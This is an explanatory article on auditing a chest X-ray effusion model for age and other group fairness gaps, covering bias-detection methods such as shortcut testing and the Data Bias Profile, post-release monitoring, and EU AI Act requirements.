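The hospital can also work out how many people a gap between groups affects. Suppose it sees 100 patients with effusion a week, 70 of them aged 60 or over, and the model finds 85% of the cases in younger patients and 75% in older ones. The model misses 17.5 older patients a week on average, compared with 10.5 if it did equally well for both groups. Seven more older patients a week therefore wait a day because of the gap. If the hospital stopped reading the X-rays that the model didn't flag, those seven might go home undiagnosed, which would make the same gap much harder to accept.

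The measure of fairness also has to suit the decision. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) compare error rates across ages because age may affect a person's risk of disease. Requiring the model to flag the same share of every age group would ignore any such difference in risk. They advise developers to consult specialists and patient groups before choosing a measure.

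This step can show that a large gap would do little harm, or that a small gap would do a lot. It doesn't establish whether the model has a gap, and people may disagree about how serious the harm would be.

### Describe how the data arose

The NIH collection has 112,120 X-rays of 30,805 patients, taken between 1992 and 2015. The hospital should ask whether its own patients and scanners are similar to those in the collection. It should also ask how often the software that labelled the images by reading their reports got a diagnosis wrong.

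Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh, in *From Explaining to Diagnosing*, use two questions from the mathematician Paola Lopez to sort the problems that such a description reveals. Do the data differ systematically from the thing they are supposed to measure? If so, does the difference result from a structural inequality in society? There are three possible results:

- **Technical bias:** the data are wrong, but not because of an inequality.
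- **Socio-technical bias:** the data are wrong because of an inequality.
- **Societal bias:** the data accurately record an unequal society.

Lopez's example is an algorithm that the Austrian employment service designed to predict job seekers' chances of finding work. The service would give support only to people with a chance between 25% and 66%, assuming that those above this range didn't need help and those below it were unlikely to benefit. Using records from before the COVID-19 pandemic to predict chances afterwards would be a technical bias. Recording only two genders, although Austrian law recognises others, was a socio-technical bias. The lower predicted chances of women and of people from outside the EU reflected real disadvantages, so Lopez classes them as societal bias.

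Better data can't remove a societal bias, but a different use of the prediction may prevent harm. A woman whose predicted chance fell from 30% to 20% because of her gender would lose her support under the Austrian rule. A service that gave the most help to people with the lowest chances could give her more help based on the same prediction.

If software misread the X-ray reports at random, that would be a technical bias. If doctors overlooked effusion in patients who had trouble describing their symptoms in the doctors' language, that would probably be a socio-technical bias. A higher rate of effusion in a poorer district because of worse living conditions would be a societal bias. Fahimi and colleagues admit that the line between socio-technical and societal bias isn't always clear. You also can't tell from a description of the data whether a fault in them changed the model.

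### Screen the data for warning signs

Ceccon and colleagues propose the Data Bias Profile, a short numerical summary with one measure for each of the three problems in their experiments. The measures don't require a separate, unbiased dataset.

The representation difference is the advantaged group's share of the data minus the disadvantaged group's. In the NIH images, 54% of the patients are men and 46% are women, so the difference is 0.08. The measure doesn't take into account the patients the system will be used on, so someone has to compare them with the training data separately. If 30% of the training images came from people aged 60 or over, the representation difference would be 0.40, with older people as the disadvantaged group. That would be fine for a hospital with the same mix of ages. But if 70% of a hospital's patients were that old, the same calculation for its patients would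 give −0.40, and the training data would badly under-represent older people.

The separation difference is a warning sign of label bias. It comes from a classifier trained on part of the data and tested on the rest, and it compares how well the classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones in each group:

separation difference = ½ × [(A − B) + (C − D)]

For men and women, with women as the disadvantaged group:

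- A is the probability that an ill man ranks above a healthy woman.
- B is the probability that an ill woman ranks above a healthy man.
- C is the AUC among men.
- D is the AUC among women.

If these four values are 0.88, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.81, the separation difference is 0.06. Wrong labels for women should make ill and healthy women harder to tell apart, which increases that difference.

The last measure is subgroup separability. Its value of 0.998 for sex in the NIH images indicates that label errors affecting one sex could do serious damage, but it is not evidence that such errors exist.

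When Ceccon and colleagues deliberately introduced each problem into their datasets, the measure for that problem generally rose and the other two stayed fairly steady. The main exception was Compas, where flipping labels barely changed the separation difference. Developers can also use the profile to choose a remedy. In the Adult data, with unmarried and divorced people as the disadvantaged group, the profile showed strong proxies and signs of label bias, and removing the strongest proxy made the model much fairer. In Folktables, where proxies were weak, removing the strongest one made almost no difference.

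Ceccon and colleagues describe the profile as a prototype. It covers only three kinds of bias and two groups at a time, and it has no thresholds for deciding when a value is too high. The separation difference would also rise if a disease were harder to see in women, even with perfect labels. It might not rise if doctors had recorded only the most obvious cases in women, because those cases are easy to rank. The experiments flipped labels at random, so they don't test that possibility.

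### Test the model where people will use it

A model that treats groups fairly in one place may not do so in another. Ghodsi, Alani and Ntoutsi (2022), in *Context matters for fairness*, trained simple models on 2019 US census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They trained one model for each of the 50 states and Puerto Rico, then tested each in all the other places. They also tested models trained on the rest of the country. Each time, they compared error rates for white people with those for Black people and for everyone else, grouped as "Other".

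The state models generally had larger gaps in error rates between groups than the national model, and the gaps varied more. California's model was among the better ones, but in the median state, its false positive rate for Black people still differed from the rate for white people by 8.1 percentage points, and its false negative rate by 12.8. Ghodsi and colleagues conclude that predictive performance also got worse outside the home state, but they publish gaps in error rates, not accuracies. The national model was also trained on far more data than any state model, so its advantage may not come only from the variety of places.

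A model can be useless even when the gap in error rates between racial groups is small. One model was trained on data from Puerto Rico in which only 12% of people earned more than $50,000. Its false negative rates elsewhere were similar for every group because it missed almost all high earners, whatever their race.

Making a model fairer in its home state didn't solve the problem. Ghodsi and colleagues gave some training examples more weight and penalised the models for relying on race. This narrowed the gaps overall, but the state models still treated the "Other" group less fairly than Black people, and the difference in false positives between these two comparisons grew. The fairer national model still had unusually large gaps between Black and white people in six states, including Missouri, Montana and Indiana. Some of these gaps may be due to chance, since Montana's data include only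 20 Black people.

Measuring how similar two places are may not be enough to predict such failures. Ghodsi and colleagues used a statistic that compares the average features of two datasets, and report that the national model tended to be fairer in states that resembled the country as a whole. But in their summary of three states, the combined gap in error rates didn't consistently rise or fall with similarity. It was 0.35 in North Carolina, whose data were the most similar to other states', 0.17 in Idaho, which was in the middle, and 0.30 in Massachusetts, the least similar. The statistic also ignores the labels, so it can't detect when the same job and education lead to different incomes in two states.

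The hospital therefore needs to test the model on a sample of its own recent X-rays. Radiologists should label them without seeing the model's answers, using CT scans for doubtful cases if possible. Reusing NIH images with their original labels would repeat any mistakes the labeling software made.

The sample must include enough ill patients from each group. Suppose the hospital finds true positive rates of 85% and 75% among 50 younger and 50 older patients with effusion. The 95% margin of error for the difference is

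1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15/50 + 0.75 × 0.25/50) ≈ 0.16

so the real gap could be anywhere from −6 to 26 percentage points. With 400 patients in each group, the margin shrinks to about 5.5 points, which is enough to show that older patients do worse. If 10% of X-rays show effusion, finding 800 cases takes about 8,000 X-rays, and more if one age group is much smaller than the other.

A good test measures how large the gap is at this hospital now, but it can't show whether the gap comes from an age shortcut, wrong training labels or a disease that looks different in older people.

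### Change the suspected cause

Brown and colleagues developed shortcut testing, or ShorT, to find out whether using a patient's age makes a model unfair. Age can legitimately help a diagnosis, so they count its influence as a shortcut only if it makes the model less fair without improving its performance much.

A network may contain information about age without using it, as the earlier discussion of race in medical images explained. Shortcut testing varies the amount of that information and checks whether fairness changes with it:

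1. Train a network that has two last layers, one to detect effusion and one to predict age. Both use the same internal features.
2. Choose how strongly the age layer affects those features during training. A positive setting makes them contain more information about age, and a negative setting makes them contain less.
3. Freeze the features and train a new layer to predict age from them. A smaller average error means that the network encodes age more strongly.
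4. Measure how much the network's error rates for effusion vary with age.
5. Repeat this for many settings, then calculate the correlation between the error in predicting age and the unfairness.

Brown and colleagues trained five networks with each of 25 settings, 125 in total. They could predict age from an ordinary effusion network, trained without an age layer, with an average error of 11.9 years. Guessing the average age for everyone gave an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained only to predict age had an error of 6.4 years. The errors for the 125 networks covered most of the range between 6.4 and 13.6 years.

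To measure unfairness, they fitted one curve to the true positive rate at each age and another to the false positive rate, and averaged the steepness of the two. They call the result separation. A value of zero means that neither rate rises or falls steadily with age. Over an age difference of Δa years, a separation of s corresponds to a change by a factor of

e^(s × Δa)

For the ordinary networks, the separation s was between 0.01 and 0.02, which Brown and colleagues describe as a difference in performance of about 11% to 22% per decade of life. These percentages apply to the odds of finding a case, so the rate itself changes by less. If a network finds 80% of cases at one age, the odds are 4 to 1. A separation of 0.02 would lower the rate to about 77% for people ten years older, but to about 64% for people forty years older.

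If the networks use age as a shortcut, those that encode it less should be fairer. They should have a larger error in predicting age and a lower separation, so the two measures should be negatively correlated. Brown and colleagues tested this on the original set of images and on two altered sets. They created a biased set by removing some older patients without effusion and some younger patients with it, and a balanced set by removing patients until the ages of those with and without effusion roughly matched. They also tested a model that recognises skin conditions, including acne.

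| Data | Difference in average age | Correlation | p-value | Shortcut detected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original | 3.1 years | −0.224 | 0.016 | Yes |
| Effusion, biased | 11.2 years | −0.668 | below 0.001 | Yes |
| Effusion, balanced | Roughly matched | 0.116 | 0.218 | No |
| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.177 | 0.075 | No |

For effusion, a larger difference in average age between patients with and without the condition went with a stronger correlation. For acne, the age difference was larger still, the model encoded age strongly, and it was much worse at recognising acne in older patients. But weakening the age information did not reliably make the model fairer. Acne may look different in older people, or the data may contain too few older patients with acne.

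The acne result is less clear than the contrast between "yes" and "no" suggests. Its correlation of −0.177 is close to the −0.224 that counted as a shortcut in the original X-rays, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The p-value also depends on how many networks the researchers train. They didn't detect a shortcut for acne, but the model may still use one.

The comparison between the biased and balanced X-rays is much more convincing. Among networks that encoded age about equally well, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years, the average separation was 0.0384 for the biased data and 0.0016 for the balanced data. An auditor who measured only how well the networks encoded age would have missed this difference.

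Shortcut testing also found a race shortcut in networks that detect enlarged hearts in CheXpert X-rays. The correlation was 0.469, which is positive because Brown and colleagues measured race encoding by AUC, which rises as encoding gets stronger. Some of the networks were fairer than the ordinary one and just as accurate.

For the imaginary hospital, the results suggest that age is a modest part of the problem and that balancing the training data might help. Networks trained on the balanced X-rays were fairer than those trained on the original data and had nearly the same AUC (0.883 compared with 0.882). Weakening the age information in networks trained on the original data also made them slightly fairer but reduced their overall performance.

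The hospital probably couldn't run this test itself, because it requires the training data and training many new networks. The result applies to the way the networks were trained, not to one finished model, and doesn't measure how much harm the shortcut does. The test can mislead if the settings barely change the age information or if a group is too small to measure unfairness reliably. Finding a shortcut doesn't rule out other causes, such as bad labels.

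### Run several detectors, with caution

Newer software makes it easier to look for group information in a model. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) combines more than 20 detection methods in one free package. The methods test for information about a group beyond what the diagnosis itself would explain. Many of them need only the lists of numbers that a model produces for each image, so an auditor can use them without access to the rest of the model.

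The researchers tested 12 of the methods on artificial data in which they controlled the strength of the shortcut. Three reported a shortcut every time, even when there was none. Requiring at least seven of the 12 to agree removed the false alarms, but this rule would miss weak shortcuts, since only five methods responded to the weakest one, presumably including the three that always respond.

On chest X-rays, excluding the three unreliable methods changes the result considerably. Across seven networks and the CheXpert images, 6 to 8 of all 13 methods reported information about patients' sex, compared with 3 to 5 of the remaining 10. On MIMIC images, only 2 of those 10 did so for age and only 2 for race. Within each network, exactly the same methods responded to age and to race. Cajas and colleagues think this may be because a yes-or-no answer hides differences in how strongly each method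 responds.

ShortKit-ML can help an auditor decide which groups to investigate. But most of the evidence it provides is about whether a model encodes group information, which Brown and colleagues' results show is a poor guide to fairness. The hospital would still need to measure error rates and test the cause.

### Keep checking after release

A model that passes every test can become unfair later. The hospital may buy a new scanner, start serving a retirement home or change its rules about who gets an X-ray. The company may also release a new version, and retraining can change the gaps between groups even when the data stay the same.

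The hospital should record the age mix of its patients, the share of each age group the model flags, and the cases the model misses. Before release, the hospital should decide what would make it change the cut-off or stop using the model, because people may be tempted to explain away a bad result once they depend on the system.

How easily the hospital can find missed cases depends on how it uses the model. If the model only changes the order of the queue, radiologists will eventually read every X-ray and find most of the cases it missed. They may still be less careful with images the model ranked low, so some of those images should go to a radiologist who hasn't seen the ranking.

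If radiologists read only the flagged X-rays, the records will have selective labels and most misses will stay hidden. The hospital would then have to check a random sample of the rest. Suppose the model flags 150 of 1,000 X-rays a week and misses 22 cases among the other 850. Checking 100 of those 850 each week would turn up two or three misses on average. Finding 65 misses, barely enough to compare age groups, would take about six months. This monitoring can detect a large change, but it may be too slow to protect the first patients affected.

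### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its strictest duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. Some qualify because of their use, such as hiring or education, and others because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed several rules and delayed others. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026.

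| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 4a, permission to use sensitive data to look for bias | 27 July 2026 |
| Article 86, right to an explanation | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 10, data quality, for listed uses such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 10, data quality, for products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Article 10 covers much of the second and third steps of the procedure. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must document where its data came from, how people prepared and labelled them, and what the data are supposed to measure. It must look for biases that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take suitable measures against them. The data must be relevant to the system's purpose, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also reflect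 the place and setting where people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires. The amendment left these requirements unchanged.

The X-ray model would probably have until August 2028 to comply with the EU AI Act's high-risk rules, since Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* confirms that medical devices stay within them. If the model is already on the market before the relevant date, the rules won't apply to it unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

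Article 4a makes it easier to test for bias. EU law restricts the use of sensitive personal data, including data about ethnicity and health, but a company may now use such data to find and correct bias if nothing else would work. The amendment extends this permission to organisations that use AI systems, such as the hospital, and to systems that aren't high-risk. It doesn't require these additional organisations to look for bias.

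The safeguards could make long-term monitoring harder. The organisation must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends, so it may have to collect the data again for the next check. It also can't share the data with others, which could prevent hospitals from pooling their records of a small group.

Providers of high-risk systems must also have a plan for monitoring them after release. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for these plans.

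Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations", from the organisation that used an AI system, of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers most of the listed uses but not products such as medical devices, so a patient at the hospital would not normally have it. However, emergency triage is a listed use, so patients could have the right if the hospital used the model to decide which emergency patients to treat first.

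The amendment did not delay Article 86, but it delayed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so it is unclear how much anyone can use the right before December 2027.

### What the law and standards leave open

The Act doesn't define "sufficiently representative", choose a measure of fairness or specify how large a gap is too large. Ceccon and colleagues point out that companies must show they have made enough effort to find and reduce bias, but "enough" isn't defined. The Act also requires both representative and accurate data without indicating which matters more, although experiments suggest that wrong labels usually do more harm than missing examples.

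Technical standards should eventually fill in some of the details, but they are late, which the European Parliament and Council give as one reason for delaying the high-risk rules. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists several pieces of guidance the Commission still has to publish in 2027.

Some of this vagueness is sensible. A gap of two percentage points may be trivial in a tool that sorts a queue and unacceptable in one that decides who gets treatment, so a single limit for all systems would be a mistake. But the Act could require companies to state which measure and limit they chose, and why.

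Article 86 has a similar gap, since it doesn't specify how to produce an explanation or check its accuracy. An explanation can easily miss a bias, as the tests with planted shortcuts showed. Even an accurate explanation of one person's case can't show that a model makes more mistakes for that person's group.

Voluntary guidance helps more with deciding what to assess than with deciding how much bias is acceptable. A 2022 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes systemic bias in institutions, statistical bias in data and models, and human bias in the people who build and use them. An assessment based on it would cover how the radiologists respond to the model as well as the model's error rates.

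According to Ceccon and colleagues' summary, a 2021 report on bias in AI by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines data bias as a property of data that, if not addressed, makes an AI system perform better for some groups than for others. This is narrower than the definition of dataset bias used here, which also covers differences that have no effect. Under the ISO definition, an auditor can't tell whether a dataset is biased just by examining it, because that depends on how a model trained on it performs.
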